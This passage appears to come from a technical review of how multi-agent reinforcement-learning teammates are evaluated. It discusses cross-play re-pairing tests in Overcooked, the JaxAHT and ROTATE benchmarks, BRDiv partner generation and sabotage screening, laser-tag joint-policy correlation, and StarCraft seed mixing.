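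The best stored response scores 0 with the partner who never presses, as it did with partner 3, but here every other policy also scores 0, so the low score reflects the partner's incompetence. The matched return makes this clear, so researchers need to report it alongside the swapped returns. Rahman and colleagues follow Peter Stone's original proposal and admit only "feasible" evaluation partners, those with whom some policy can earn more than a threshold set by an expert. The partner on Coordination Ring whose own best response earns nothing would fail any threshold above zero.

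Each stored response matches the alternating partner in half the rounds and scores 5. A learner that switches between the two responses every round can score 10, although it presses only buttons it already used in training. Since neither stored response works well alone, this counts as generalisation under the definition used so far, but it is limited because the same learner would score 0 with a partner who always presses 3.

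The copier, which did well with partners 3 and 4, is now always one press behind, so it scores 1 if its opening guess is right and 0 otherwise. A low score therefore does not show that a learner memorises, because a learner can generalise to one group of partners and fail with another.

Beating M(p) therefore rules out that the learner replays a single stored policy from start to finish. It does not rule out that the learner recombines pieces of stored responses, or that it has one all-purpose policy that works tolerably with every partner.

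### Recombining stored responses

CooT's training method gives some reason to take recombination seriously. It builds on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced this network in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and proved that, under ideal conditions, a modified version of it behaves exactly like posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes posterior sampling as working out how probable each task is given the context, drawing one task according to those probabilities, and then following the optimal policy for that task.

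If the tasks are 36 training partners, this procedure draws one partner and plays the best response to that partner for the whole episode. This is the argument's memorising learner, and M(p) limits its score. Under the conditions of the proof, a network that learned its training data perfectly would also be a memorising learner.

The modification in the proof matters here. Lee and colleagues let the network see the states and actions from earlier in the current episode, which keeps it to the policy it has drawn. The original version, without that record, only approximates posterior sampling in tasks with more than one step. CooT resembles the original, though it also receives a short run of recent states. If the query state gives no clue to the partner's identity, a perfectly trained network of the original kind would choose action a in state s with probability

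Σᵢ P(i | C) · bᵢ(a | s)

where P(i | C) is the probability of training partner i given the context C, and bᵢ is that partner's best response. The network makes a fresh draw at each step, so it can follow one stored response now and another a moment later. M(p) does not limit a policy like this. Random mixing has its own limits, though. In the button game it would average 5 with the alternating partner if it gave both responses equal weight, and it would still score 0 with partner 3.

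The theory does not describe CooT exactly, because the proof assumes that the actions recorded in a context depend only on what the agent had observed by then. In CooT's training contexts, the cook had already trained with its partner, so the cook's own actions help identify the partner. At test time, the recorded actions are CooT's and do not contain this clue.

Wang and colleagues also cite a guarantee from the same theory to explain why CooT should come closer to the best possible play as it sees more episodes. The guarantee limits the total shortfall over K episodes to an amount that grows roughly with √K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks. But the limit is proportional to a constant C, which must be at least as large as the ratio of any task's probability at test time to its probability in training. A partner that cannot occur in training has a training probability of zero,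 so no finite C is large enough. One could instead treat the 36 partners as a sample from a wider distribution that includes the evaluation partners, but the network would then have to learn that distribution from the sample, and whether it does is the question at issue.

Networks do not always learn the ideal solution, and this can be an advantage. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a problem simple enough that they could calculate what a perfect memoriser would do. Each task was a hidden vector w of eight numbers. A transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output y = w · x plus noise, and had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples. The training tasks used a fixed set of M vectors.

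The best possible predictor for those training tasks estimates w by a weighted average of the stored vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ qᵢ wᵢ, with qᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of vector wᵢ's squared errors on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. This memoriser is more capable than one that replays a single response, because it can blend several. The best predictor for new vectors is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates w from the examples without keeping a list of known tasks.

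With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer's errors closely matched the memoriser's, which were very low on the training tasks and high on new ones. With more vectors, the transformer did much better than the memoriser on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks. More training examples per task made the transformer behave more like the memoriser below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, and more like ridge regression above it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising predictions, both in regression and in a task about drawing balls from urns.

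These thresholds do not transfer to Overcooked. Raventós and colleagues found that even within regression, the threshold rose with the number of dimensions and the size of the network. CooT's 36 partners are few by comparison, but each supplies thousands of labelled decisions, and partners cooking in the same kitchen have far more in common than random vectors do.

The method also applies here if researchers have saved the training partners and their best responses. They can calculate how well each training partner explains a new partner's behaviour and blend the best responses accordingly. They can then compare the learner's action probabilities with the blend's in the same states, and have the blend play with the evaluation partners. If the learner resembles the blend and scores no better, recombination is a sufficient explanation. A clearly higher score for the learner would rule out this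 particular way of recombining.

A stronger control would train a selector for each evaluation partner. At each step the selector chooses which stored response acts next, and it learns by trial and error to maximise its return. That return estimates the best that any recombination of stored responses could achieve. In the button game the selector would score 0 with partner 3 and 10 with the alternating partner, so recombination could not explain the copier's score of 9 with partner 3.

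In Overcooked, the selector would need restrictions. With only six actions, if 36 responses each chose one uniformly and independently at random, the chance that none chose a given action would be about 0.1%. Real responses agree more often than that, but a selector free to switch at every step could still assemble almost any behaviour, so its high return would reveal little about what a learner had stored. Requiring it to keep each response for, say, 20 steps would give a more useful limit. With the alternating partner, a selector that had to keep each response for two rounds would be back to 5.

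### Unfamiliar states and clashing conventions

A swapped pair may do badly even when the two policies don't conflict. *OvercookedV2* illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which can light either of two bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal. An odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other, whichever button Alice chose, so the players have nothing to agree on. Ten separately trained pairs did well together but failed when re-paired, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob with wider experience, trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, scored perfectly with all of these Alices.

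The same may be true of much of Overcooked. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler and colleagues) trained ten agents per layout in ordinary self-play and ten more from varied starting states. It collected these states by having all the agents play with each other and saving every tenth state. Each agent then trained only with itself, starting from the saved states, so no two agents could develop a shared convention by training together. The table gives average returns.

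| Layout | Ordinary starts: self-play | Ordinary starts: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

On Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, varied starts almost remove the gap. On Coordination Ring, the layout Wang and colleagues used for the re-pairing test, varied starts raise cross-play returns from 45% of self-play returns to 74%. But a gap of 71 points remains there, down from 118, so unfamiliar states do not account for all of it.

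Those agents were all rewarded for delivering soup. Partners with hidden rewards can need different responses, even in familiar situations. A cook trained to leave the dishes to its partner will deliver no soup with a partner that never picks them up, however many kitchen states the cook has encountered.

A learner that replays a stored response will fail with a new partner whenever that response does, whatever the reason for the failure. The reason matters once a learner succeeds, because it may have succeeded only by seeing more of the kitchen in training than any specialist did. CooT trained on games from all 36 pairs, whereas each best response trained with one partner.

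Researchers could separate the explanations by retraining the best responses from varied starting states and repeating the swap. If the returns stay low, the partners do need different responses. If the returns recover, the original best responses were too weak a baseline, and the learner should have to beat the retrained ones. The choice of partners can also lower the returns, since some procedures, including Rahman and colleagues', train partners specifically to do badly with one another's best responses.

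### One policy for every partner

Suppose the button game had a fifth button that earned half a point per round whatever the partner did. A learner that always pressed it would score 5 with partners 3 and 4. This would beat the best stored response, which scores 0, even though the learner had not adapted to either partner.

The closest equivalent in Overcooked is making the soup alone. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this by counting how often one cook's action made the other's possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They call such a dependence constructive if the object ends up contributing to the team's goal and the cooks do not merely pass it back and forth.

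They compared Forced Coordination with Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything. In self-play on Counter Circuit, HSP and another population-trained agent, COLE, both earned 120 points, but COLE's games averaged 10.2 constructive dependences and HSP's averaged 1.8. In games with people, the correlation between return and constructive dependences was 0.81 on Forced Coordination and 0.19 on Counter Circuit. A good score was therefore weak evidence of cooperation where cooperation was optional.

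Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner. COLE ignored 89% of these onions, and HSP ignored all of them. An agent that was adapting to this partner should have used more. However, their measure counts only objects that change hands, so it misses other kinds of adaptation, such as learning to step aside for a partner. That may be the more useful skill on a narrow ring-shaped layout.

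Choosing a layout that requires cooperation does not fully solve the problem, since two cooks may need each other without having to adapt to each other. Behaviour cloning, which ignores the partner's identity, came close to the best possible returns on Bothway Coordination, where only one side of the kitchen has access to the plates and the serving station. Similarly, in LeRoy and Kolb's drone task, agents with no component for modelling teammates did about as well with new teammates after ordinary training as after training with rotating partners.

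Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the learner with the best policy that has no memory, trained to earn the highest average return across the whole evaluation population. In the original button game with partners 3 and 4, this policy averages at most 5, because no press can match both partners. The copier scores 9, so it must be using what it has seen. In Overcooked, even a policy without memory can react to where the partner is standing and what it is holding, so the comparison would isolate what the learner gains from remembering earlier play.

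Rising returns over several episodes are another sign of adaptation, but flat returns are ambiguous. Jing and colleagues tested two transformer learners with held-out partners trained by reinforcement learning, a milder change than their hand-written partners. On familiar layouts, the learners scored moderately better than with the hand-written partners, but their scores still barely improved across episodes. This could mean that they used an all-purpose policy, or that they adapted within the first episode and had nothing left to gain, as the copier does after a single round.

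In a more decisive control, the learner plays with partner 4 while its record shows partner 3's presses throughout. The copier then presses 3 in every round after the first, and its score falls from at least 9 to no more than 1. The learner that always presses the fifth button still scores 5. For CooT, this would mean filling the context with five episodes from another evaluation partner and keeping them there. Wang and colleagues' partner-switching experiment is similar, but they report how long CooT took to recover, not how much it lost at the start. CooT earns most of its return on Coordination Ring even with an empty context, so at most a modest part of that return can come from remembering earlier episodes.

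## The JaxAHT benchmark: checking the best responses themselves

The re-pairing test uses each partner's own best response as the standard, so it can mislead if that response is poor. The *JaxAHT* library, which appeared in September 2026, makes it possible to check how good these responses are. It contains a fixed set of evaluation partners for three games, a best response trained for each partner, and matrices showing how well every partner does with every response.

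### Partners for three games

The games are Overcooked, level-based foraging and Hanabi. In level-based foraging, players walk around a grid and collect food. Each player and food item has a level, and players can pick up an item only if their combined level is at least the item's. Researchers often set the levels so that two players have to collect every item together. Hanabi is a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints to help the team play its cards in the right order.

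Some partners follow hand-written rules. In Overcooked, one fetches onions, one handles the plates and deliveries, and one does the whole job alone. In foraging, some partners choose the order in which to collect the food before the episode starts, others choose each item as they go, and a third kind waits for its teammate to stand next to an item before approaching it. Eight Hanabi partners follow rules from earlier research.

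A second group of partners was trained with reinforcement learning, some through ordinary self-play and others through methods that push partners to differ. A third group is based on human play. Its Overcooked partners imitate games recorded by Carroll and colleagues. For foraging, JaxAHT's developers recruited 180 people, kept 1,299 of their games, and trained a policy to score well while still playing like a person.

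To build the matrices, the developers froze each partner and trained a new policy as its response for 10 million time steps, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then played every partner with every response. The partners are the rows and the responses are the columns, the reverse of the tables in earlier sections.

### Where the diagonal dominates

Matched pairs generally have the highest returns in all three games, so most partners seem to need their own response. But some blocks of swapped pairs also score well, especially among partners of the same type, such as those trained with PPO. A response trained for one self-play cook can therefore work with another.

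The developers show the matrices as heat maps without averages, but *ROTATE*, a related project by Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), gives some figures. Its algorithm trains a learner while repeatedly creating new partners that the learner handles badly. On level-based foraging, these partners averaged a return of 0.499, out of a maximum of 0.5, with their own best responses and 0.427 with each other's. Swapped pairs thus kept 86% of the matched return. The gap was much wider on Counter Circuit.

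High returns within a type make memorisation easier. Fictitious Co-Play, Strouse and colleagues' method of training a learner with self-play agents at several stages of training, did especially well with the self-play partners in ROTATE's evaluation. Its learner may already have had suitable responses to them. JaxAHT's matrices cannot show whether it did, because they do not include the best responses to a learner's own training partners.

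The developers also considered whether two partners might behave almost identically but have best responses that are each too brittle to work with the other partner. They trained a network to recognise each matched pair from recordings of its games. On Coordination Ring, the network's internal representations of different pairs were mostly separate. This is weak evidence against brittleness, because the recordings included the best response's actions as well as the partner's, and training rewarded the network for finding any difference between pairs. Small quirks in the best responses could have been enough to separate pairs whose partners behaved almost identically.

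### When another policy beats the matched response

A policy trained from scratch with one partner may not find the best way to play with it. JaxAHT's developers therefore used the highest return in each partner's row, whichever response earned it, as their estimate of the best possible return with that partner. Learners in their later benchmark sometimes exceeded this estimate, even though they had not trained with those partners.

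The developers think this happens because practice with many partners teaches skills that transfer, while a beginner paired with one difficult partner may rarely score and so have little to learn from. Longer training may also account for some of the difference, since the learners trained for at least 30 million steps and each best response trained for 10 million.

The best figures for the size of such errors come from ROTATE. Its algorithm trains each new partner and a best response to it at the same time. Wang, Nativi and colleagues took five of the resulting partners on Counter Circuit and trained a second response to each from scratch, for twice as long.

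| Partner | Response trained alongside it | Response trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 107.2 | 109.0 |
| **6** | 113.4 | 136.8 |
| **7** | 178.4 | 149.3 |
| **12** | 116.1 | 117.5 |
| **18** | 130.3 | 137.3 |

The two columns differ by 0.9 points on average, so neither method is consistently better. But for partners 6 and 7, the weaker response falls short of the stronger one by about a sixth. The true shortfall may be larger, since the stronger response may not be the best possible. On foraging, the two methods differ by no more than 0.01.

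In a hypothetical example, partner P is hard to learn with, and the response trained for it earns 80 of a possible 120 points. Partner Q is easy to learn with, and its response earns all 100 possible points.

| | Partner P | Partner Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Response trained for P** | 80 | 30 |
| **Response trained for Q** | 90 | 100 |
| **Learner A** | 96 | 60 |
| **Learner B** | 66 | 89 |
| **True best response** | 120 | 100 |

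P needs a response of its own, because a true best response would earn 30 points more with P than the swapped response does. Comparing only the swapped and matched responses would suggest otherwise, since the swapped one earns more with P.

The error also affects BR-prox, which divides the learner's return by the best response's return. The table below gives each learner's average BR-prox over the two partners, using three different values for the best return with P.

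| Best return assumed for P | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| **80, from the matched response** | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| **96, the highest return seen** | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| **120, the true best** | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Learner B is better by the true measure, but both estimates rank learner A first. Underestimating the best return with P gives that partner too much weight in the average, which favours the learner that does well with P.

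JaxAHT's developers used the highest return seen with each partner, including returns earned by the learners being tested. This prevents scores above 1 and reduces the error, but it makes the scores depend on which learners take part. Without learner A, the figure for P would have been 90, and learner B would have scored 0.81. The developers suggest training future best responses from an already capable learner instead of from scratch.

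The same problem applies to the CooT partner whose best response earned no reward on Coordination Ring. It may be impossible to score with this partner, or training may have failed to find a response that works. Testing whether any other policy can score with it would help distinguish the two.

Poorly trained best responses can hide a real difference between partners. They can also make partners look more different than they are, as happened with the Overcooked agents that had seen too few kitchen states.

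### Partners trained to be incompatible

Some evaluation partners have low swapped returns because their training rewarded it. BRDiv, which Rahman and colleagues introduced to avoid superficial differences, trains a set of partners and their best responses together. The similarly named BR-Div measure, used to choose CooT's evaluation partners, only compares how often events occur in the kitchen.

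Let Cᵢⱼ be the return of partner i with the best response to partner j. BRDiv maximises

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)

The first term rewards high returns for matched pairs. The other two reward a large gap between each matched pair's return and the returns of the swapped pairs in the same row and column. With K partners, the whole expression equals (2K − 1) times the sum of the matched returns, minus twice the sum of the swapped returns.

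In level-based foraging, this produced partners that collected three items in different orders, and the best response to one order did not work for the others. In a similar version of the game, ROTATE's partners were much more interchangeable. How incompatible the partners are therefore depends on the training method as well as the game.

BRDiv can also miss useful conventions. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* gives an example in which two players each choose one of three actions and receive these rewards:

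| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **Action 3** | 4 | 4 | 6 |

There are three conventions, one for each action. A set of three partners that covers them all has matched returns of 22 in total and swapped returns of 16, so its BRDiv score is 5 × 22 − 2 × 16 = 78. If two partners choose action 1 and the third chooses action 2, the totals are 26 and 20, and the score rises to 5 × 26 − 2 × 20 = 90. The set that duplicates the first convention scores higher than the set that includes the third because action 3 still earns 4 points with the wrong partner.

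The paper's alternative, L-BRDiv, maximises only the matched returns, on condition that each matched pair beats the related swapped pairs by at least a small margin τ:

Cᵢⱼ + τ ≤ Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼᵢ + τ ≤ Cᵢᵢ, for all i ≠ j

L-BRDiv enforces these conditions with Lagrange multipliers, which are penalty weights adjusted during training. The three different conventions satisfy the conditions, but duplicates break them. In the experiments, L-BRDiv found all three conventions and BRDiv found two. On foraging, where three items allow six orders, L-BRDiv found five orders in three of its four runs and four orders in the other.

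### How incompatibility becomes sabotage

A partner can lower its swapped returns either by following a different convention or by not cooperating with unfamiliar agents. For example, one partner in the ten-round button game might always press 1 and another always press 2. Each best response presses its own partner's button first, then copies whatever its current partner last pressed. Matched pairs score 10 and swapped pairs score 9, so BRDiv's score is 3 × 20 − 2 × 18 = 24.

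If each partner stops pressing buttons for good after the first mismatch, matched pairs still score 10, but swapped pairs score 0, and BRDiv's score rises to 60. The score would also reach 60 without sabotage if the best responses never copied, but BRDiv's objective does not favour that solution.

With a partner that gives up in this way, a learner that copies earns nothing unless its first guess is right, even though it could work with any willing partner. The partner still looks like an excellent choice for the re-pairing test, because its own best response earns the maximum, so it is clearly competent, and responses trained for partners with other buttons earn nothing.

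The learner could find the right button in at most four games by trying a different one at the start of each game. If the partner required a secret sequence of five presses, the learner would face 1,024 possibilities. It would succeed only if it happened to act like the intended partner, which is why *Minimum Coverage Sets* describes such partners as difficult to train with.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues propose distinguishing sabotage from an unfamiliar convention by asking whether any teammate could still do well from the situation that the partner and learner have reached. After a mismatch with the partner who gives up, nobody can score. With a partner who always presses 3, a teammate who switched to 3 could still win every remaining round.

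They treat sabotage as a property of the training objective, because the same behaviour can have an innocent cause. Their example is a robot chef that stops for safety when someone comes too close, and then blocks a narrow kitchen for the rest of the episode. A partner that behaves this way would spoil the re-pairing test whether or not it was trained to sabotage.

They tested their idea in a game of up to five rounds. In each round, two players earn a point if they both choose H or both choose T, and nothing if they choose one of each. Either can also choose S, which costs the team a point and ends the game. They trained partners to maximise the gap between the best response's return and the learner's, measured from the start of the game. In more than a third of the 341 possible positions, the resulting partners almost always chose S.

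Rewarding partners for doing well with their best response from the start of a game helped only partly. Even with the largest reward tested, the average probability of S was 0.21. ROTATE also measures the gap from positions in the middle of games, and rewards the partner if its best response could still do well from there. This reduced the probability of S to nearly zero.

Researchers could use a similar handover to check evaluation partners. They would let a swapped pair play for a while, then replace the stranger with the partner's own best response. If returns recovered, that would show the partner would still cooperate with a suitable teammate. But the best response would need training in such situations, or it might fail because they were unfamiliar.

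Whether evaluations should exclude saboteurs is debatable. *Minimum Coverage Sets* argues that methods should not rule them out in general, because real teammates may behave that way, although its experiments hid the information partners would need to recognise strangers. Wang, Nativi and colleagues assume that evaluation partners act in good faith. This assumption is more useful for testing memorisation, because a saboteur defeats both learners that memorise and those that generalise.

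### Screening ROTATE's evaluation partners

Wang, Nativi and colleagues built a set of 9 to 13 evaluation partners for each task, using self-play, BRDiv and hand-written rules. They adjusted BRDiv's weights to avoid partners with high matched returns but near-zero swapped returns, a pattern they took as a sign of sabotage. They then removed candidates whose matched and swapped returns were similar, because these added no variety.

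Returns alone are a crude way to detect sabotage. A partner that always presses 3 also has a matched return of 10 and swapped returns of 0 if the other responses are rigid, so this screening could exclude partners that have unusual conventions but aren't sabotaging. The researchers cite the large gap between matched and swapped returns as evidence that the partners use diverse conventions, but the second step helped produce that gap by removing partners without one.

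The BRDiv partners that remained were often less productive than the others. On Coordination Ring, the highest returns seen with them ranged from 168 to 217, compared with 247 to 286 for the self-play partners. On foraging, no policy collected more than 62.5% of the food with one of them. These partners may be less cooperative, or training may have failed to find good responses to them.

The researchers used a more direct test on the partners that ROTATE generated for training. They replaced some of the best response's actions with random ones, reasoning that a partner who depends on a secret signal should suddenly stop cooperating. On Counter Circuit, the average return fell only from 140.6 to 140.4 with 10% random actions, then gradually to 102.3 with 50%. In the button game, 10% random presses would reduce the expected score from 10 to 9.25 with an honest partner, but to about 6.7 with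 the partner who gives up. The same test would be a useful addition to the screening of evaluation partners.

### No consistent winner

With these evaluation partners, ROTATE had the highest average score on five of six tasks, though some of its leads were small. On Coordination Ring, for example, it averaged 115.5 points, compared with 111.6 for CoMeDi. CoMeDi trains partners to differ from earlier ones but also to cooperate when conventions are partly mixed.

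JaxAHT's developers ran a larger comparison with their own partner agents. For most methods, they tried 140 combinations of training settings on each task, chose the best using a separate set of partners, and then trained five learners with those settings. The tasks were two sizes of foraging grid, two Overcooked layouts and a small version of Hanabi.

Methods that explicitly model the partner had mixed results. One of them, MeLIBA, clearly beat ordinary PPO on both Overcooked layouts, but did about the same on foraging and much worse on Hanabi. The developers suggest it helps in Overcooked because cooks must take complementary roles, so the right response changes sharply with the partner.

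ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall among the methods for producing training partners. Each came first on at least one task, but none was consistently best.

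## Laser tag: teammates swapped between identical training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used an early version of the re-pairing test in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They studied independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns by itself and treats the others as part of its surroundings. They suspected that such agents fit too closely to the ones they learn with. To measure this, they trained the same pair of players several times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as the starting weights. Then they swapped players between the runs.

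Unlike the Overcooked test, this one includes the learners themselves in the matrix. If their returns fall when they are paired with a player from another run, this is direct evidence that they learned something specific to their own training partner.

### The joint-policy correlation matrix

In laser tag, two players move around a small walled grid and fire beams of light. Each sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. A player hit twice goes back to a starting point, and the other player earns 1 point. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

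Each run produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. The joint-policy correlation matrix has a row for each run's player 1 and a column for each run's player 2. Each cell contains the points that the two players earn between them, averaged over 100 episodes. If D is the mean of the diagonal cells and O is the mean of the others, the average proportional loss is

R = (D − O) / D

On the smallest map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, so R = 10.41 / 30.44 = 0.342. Swapped pairs earned about a third less than matched pairs, although every player had trained in the same way. The table gives the results for all the games.

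| Game | Matched mean (D) | Swapped mean (O) | Loss (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laser tag, smallest map** | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| **Laser tag, middle map** | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| **Laser tag, largest map** | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| **Gathering** | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| **Pathfinding** | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The published loss for the middle map does not match the means reported for it, which give 60.7%, but the loss rises with map size either way. Lanctot and colleagues link this rise to how much the players can see. On the smallest map they see almost everything, while on larger maps they more often have to act without knowing where the other player is, and a guess based on one opponent's habits may be wrong for another.

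In the gathering game, players collect apples for 1 point each and cannot tag each other. In pathfinding, each player has its own destination, and both earn a point when both have arrived. Swapping players made almost no difference in either game, presumably because neither requires coordination. Pathfinding players share a reward, but each can take its own route whoever its partner is. The small loss is therefore not evidence that they could adapt to a partner, so a shared reward is not enough to make the test informative.

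Laser tag is an awkward test of teamwork because the players score by shooting each other. It is not purely competitive, since a tagged player loses no points and the matrix adds both players' scores together. One of the paper's reviewers at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, objected that the experiments included no collaborative games. This objection affects how to interpret the lower scores of players from different runs. They might score less because they fail to find each other, or because each is harder to hit for an opponent that has not learned its habits. Either would show that the players relied on a familiar opponent, which is not quite the same as failing to cooperate.

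### When separate runs learn the same habits

A small loss can also occur in a task that does require coordination, if every run learns compatible behaviour. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes NOMAD, which takes a policy that imitates human drivers in one city and adapts it to another through self-play on the new city's maps. The researchers trained it with five seeds and paired the resulting drivers in every combination. In the most successful version for a move from Boston to Singapore, the success rate was 94.3% for both matched and swapped seeds.

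They attribute this to the common starting point, since every run began with the same human-like policy and was penalised for moving far from it. Many scenes may also have needed little coordination, because the median test scene began with three vehicles and typically only about half were moving.

In *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved that, under idealised conditions, a large enough reward for unpredictable actions makes all seeds converge to the same joint policy, so swapping teammates between runs doesn't lower the score. An agent trained this way could show no drop in score after a swap and still be unable to work with a partner that follows a different convention.

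### Training against mixtures of earlier policies

Lanctot and colleagues' remedy was to train each player against a varied set of opponents instead of a single one. Their general method, policy-space response oracles, builds up this set in steps:

1. Each player starts with a set containing one policy, which acts at random.
2. The algorithm plays the two players' policies against each other and records the average returns in a table.
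3. It uses the table to assign a probability to each policy in each player's set. These probabilities define a mixture.
4. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning. In every training episode, it faces a fixed policy drawn from the other player's mixture, so the new policy becomes an approximate best response to the mixture as a whole.
5. The algorithm adds the new policies to the sets and returns to step 2.

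Several older methods differ only in the mixture they use. Iterated best response puts all the probability on the opponent's latest finished policy, fictitious play spreads it equally over all the earlier policies, and independent reinforcement learning puts it all on the policy that the opponent is still training. Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy at least a small probability, so that a new policy could not specialise against just a few.

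The ten-round button game shows why a mixture might help. A player that trains only with a partner who always presses 1 can score 10 without watching the partner. If half its training games are with a partner who always presses 2, pressing 1 throughout averages only 5. The player then does better by watching its partner, since starting with 1 and then copying the partner's last press averages 9.5.

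However, the player could start with 1 and switch permanently to 2 after a mismatch. This strategy also averages 9.5, but it would score 0 with a partner who always presses 3. Training with a mixture rewards the player for telling its training partners apart, which it can do without learning how to handle new ones.

Policy-space response oracles can be slow, because each new policy may have to relearn the game's basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues therefore used a faster approximation called deep cognitive hierarchies, which fixes the number of levels in advance and trains a policy for every level at the same time. Each policy trains against a mixture of the opponent's policies from its own level and below, with a random policy at level 0. The training processes exchange saved copies of their policies only periodically, so each faces slightly outdated opponents.

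With ten levels, the losses in laser tag were much smaller:

| Laser tag map | Matched mean (D) | Swapped mean (O) | Loss (R) | Loss with independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallest** | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% | 34.2% |
| **Middle** | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| **Largest** | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% | 71.7% |

The middle map's published loss again disagrees with its means, which this time give 13.1%.

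A proportional loss can shrink because matched pairs get worse, so the mean returns matter too. On the largest map, the matched return fell by 7%, while the swapped return nearly tripled, from 5.71 to 15.90. Most of the reduction in proportional loss therefore came from better play with teammates from other runs. In pathfinding, where there was almost no loss to remove, the new method lowered the matched return by 17%.

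These players chose among their ten levels according to the final mixture, which might alone have made them less dependent on a particular opponent. Lanctot and colleagues checked this by testing only the top-level policy. Its losses were 14.7%, 27% and 11.8% from the smallest map to the largest, far below those of independent learners. The mixture did better on the first two maps and slightly worse on the largest. On the largest map, the loss fell from 24.6% with three levels to 15.6% with five, but only to 15.0% with ten.

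All the swapped players were trained with the same method, so the results do not show how well they would play with teammates trained differently.

### Matched and mismatched seeds in StarCraft

In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in games where the agents share all their rewards. They were studying an extension of ad hoc teamwork in which several learners may join the same team, and they needed teammates with incompatible conventions. To get them, they trained teams with five standard algorithms, using several seeds for each.

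In one task, three predators chased a prey and earned a point for every step in which at least two of them touched it. The other tasks were battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controlled one soldier and the team fought a computer-controlled enemy. To test how well two teams played together, the researchers mixed their members in every possible proportion and averaged the results. With five soldiers, for example, they combined one from the first team with four from the second, then two with three, and so on.

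Teams that had trained together generally earned more than teams that mixed agents from different seeds. This is clearer evidence of failed cooperation than the laser tag result, because the agents had no reason to compete. But it does not show how common the problem is, because Wang, Durugkar and colleagues kept only tasks with a significant gap. They dropped three StarCraft battles and Spread, a task in which agents have to cover different landmarks. Spread seems to require a division of labour, so a task's description does not reliably predict whether swapping teammates will lower returns.

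The gap also varied among the tasks they kept. When five soldiers fought six, teams trained with the VDN algorithm averaged 17.2 by themselves and 8.8 when mixed with teams trained with another algorithm, MAPPO. When ten fought eleven, the averages were 19.9 and 16.5.

### Agents that ignore their observations

Agents can sometimes win StarCraft battles by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only the time step and their own identity number. On several maps, these agents did as well as agents with normal observations. They also won often when eight soldiers fought nine, though less often than agents that could see the battle. Each map in the original benchmark always began with the same units in the same positions, so a team could learn one sequence and replay it. Their new version of the benchmark, *SMACv2*, varies the units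 and their starting positions.

This does not explain every loss from mixing seeds. In the scenario where five soldiers fight six, Ellis and colleagues found that agents without observations could not learn a good policy, but Wang, Durugkar and colleagues found that mixing seeds still reduced performance. Agents can therefore respond to what they observe and also depend on their teammates' habits.

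*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents come to coordinate without using their observations. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action, predict what the other three will choose, and share a reward for correct predictions. Each agent can see what its two neighbours did in the previous round. The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received no observations, even though success seems to require observing the others carefully.

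They then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions. The table gives the average returns.

| Agents | All four trained together | Two replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **With observations and memory** | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| **With observations, no memory** | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| **Blind, with a memory network** | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| **Blind, no memory** | 9.23 | 4.62 |

In their original teams, blind agents did almost as well as the others. Blind agents without memory receive the same empty input every round, so they cannot vary their behaviour in response to anything. They can still succeed if each agent nearly always chooses the same action and the others always predict it.

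Agents that could see learned something similar. The measured link between their observations and their actions was weak, and when their partners changed, they lost about half their return, as the blind agents did.

Such a convention can form the way people come to keep left in a passage. Once each agent's action is entirely predictable, observing it adds no information. The game has four actions, so if every agent in a team came from a different run, and each run had settled on its actions at random, only a quarter of the predictions would be right.

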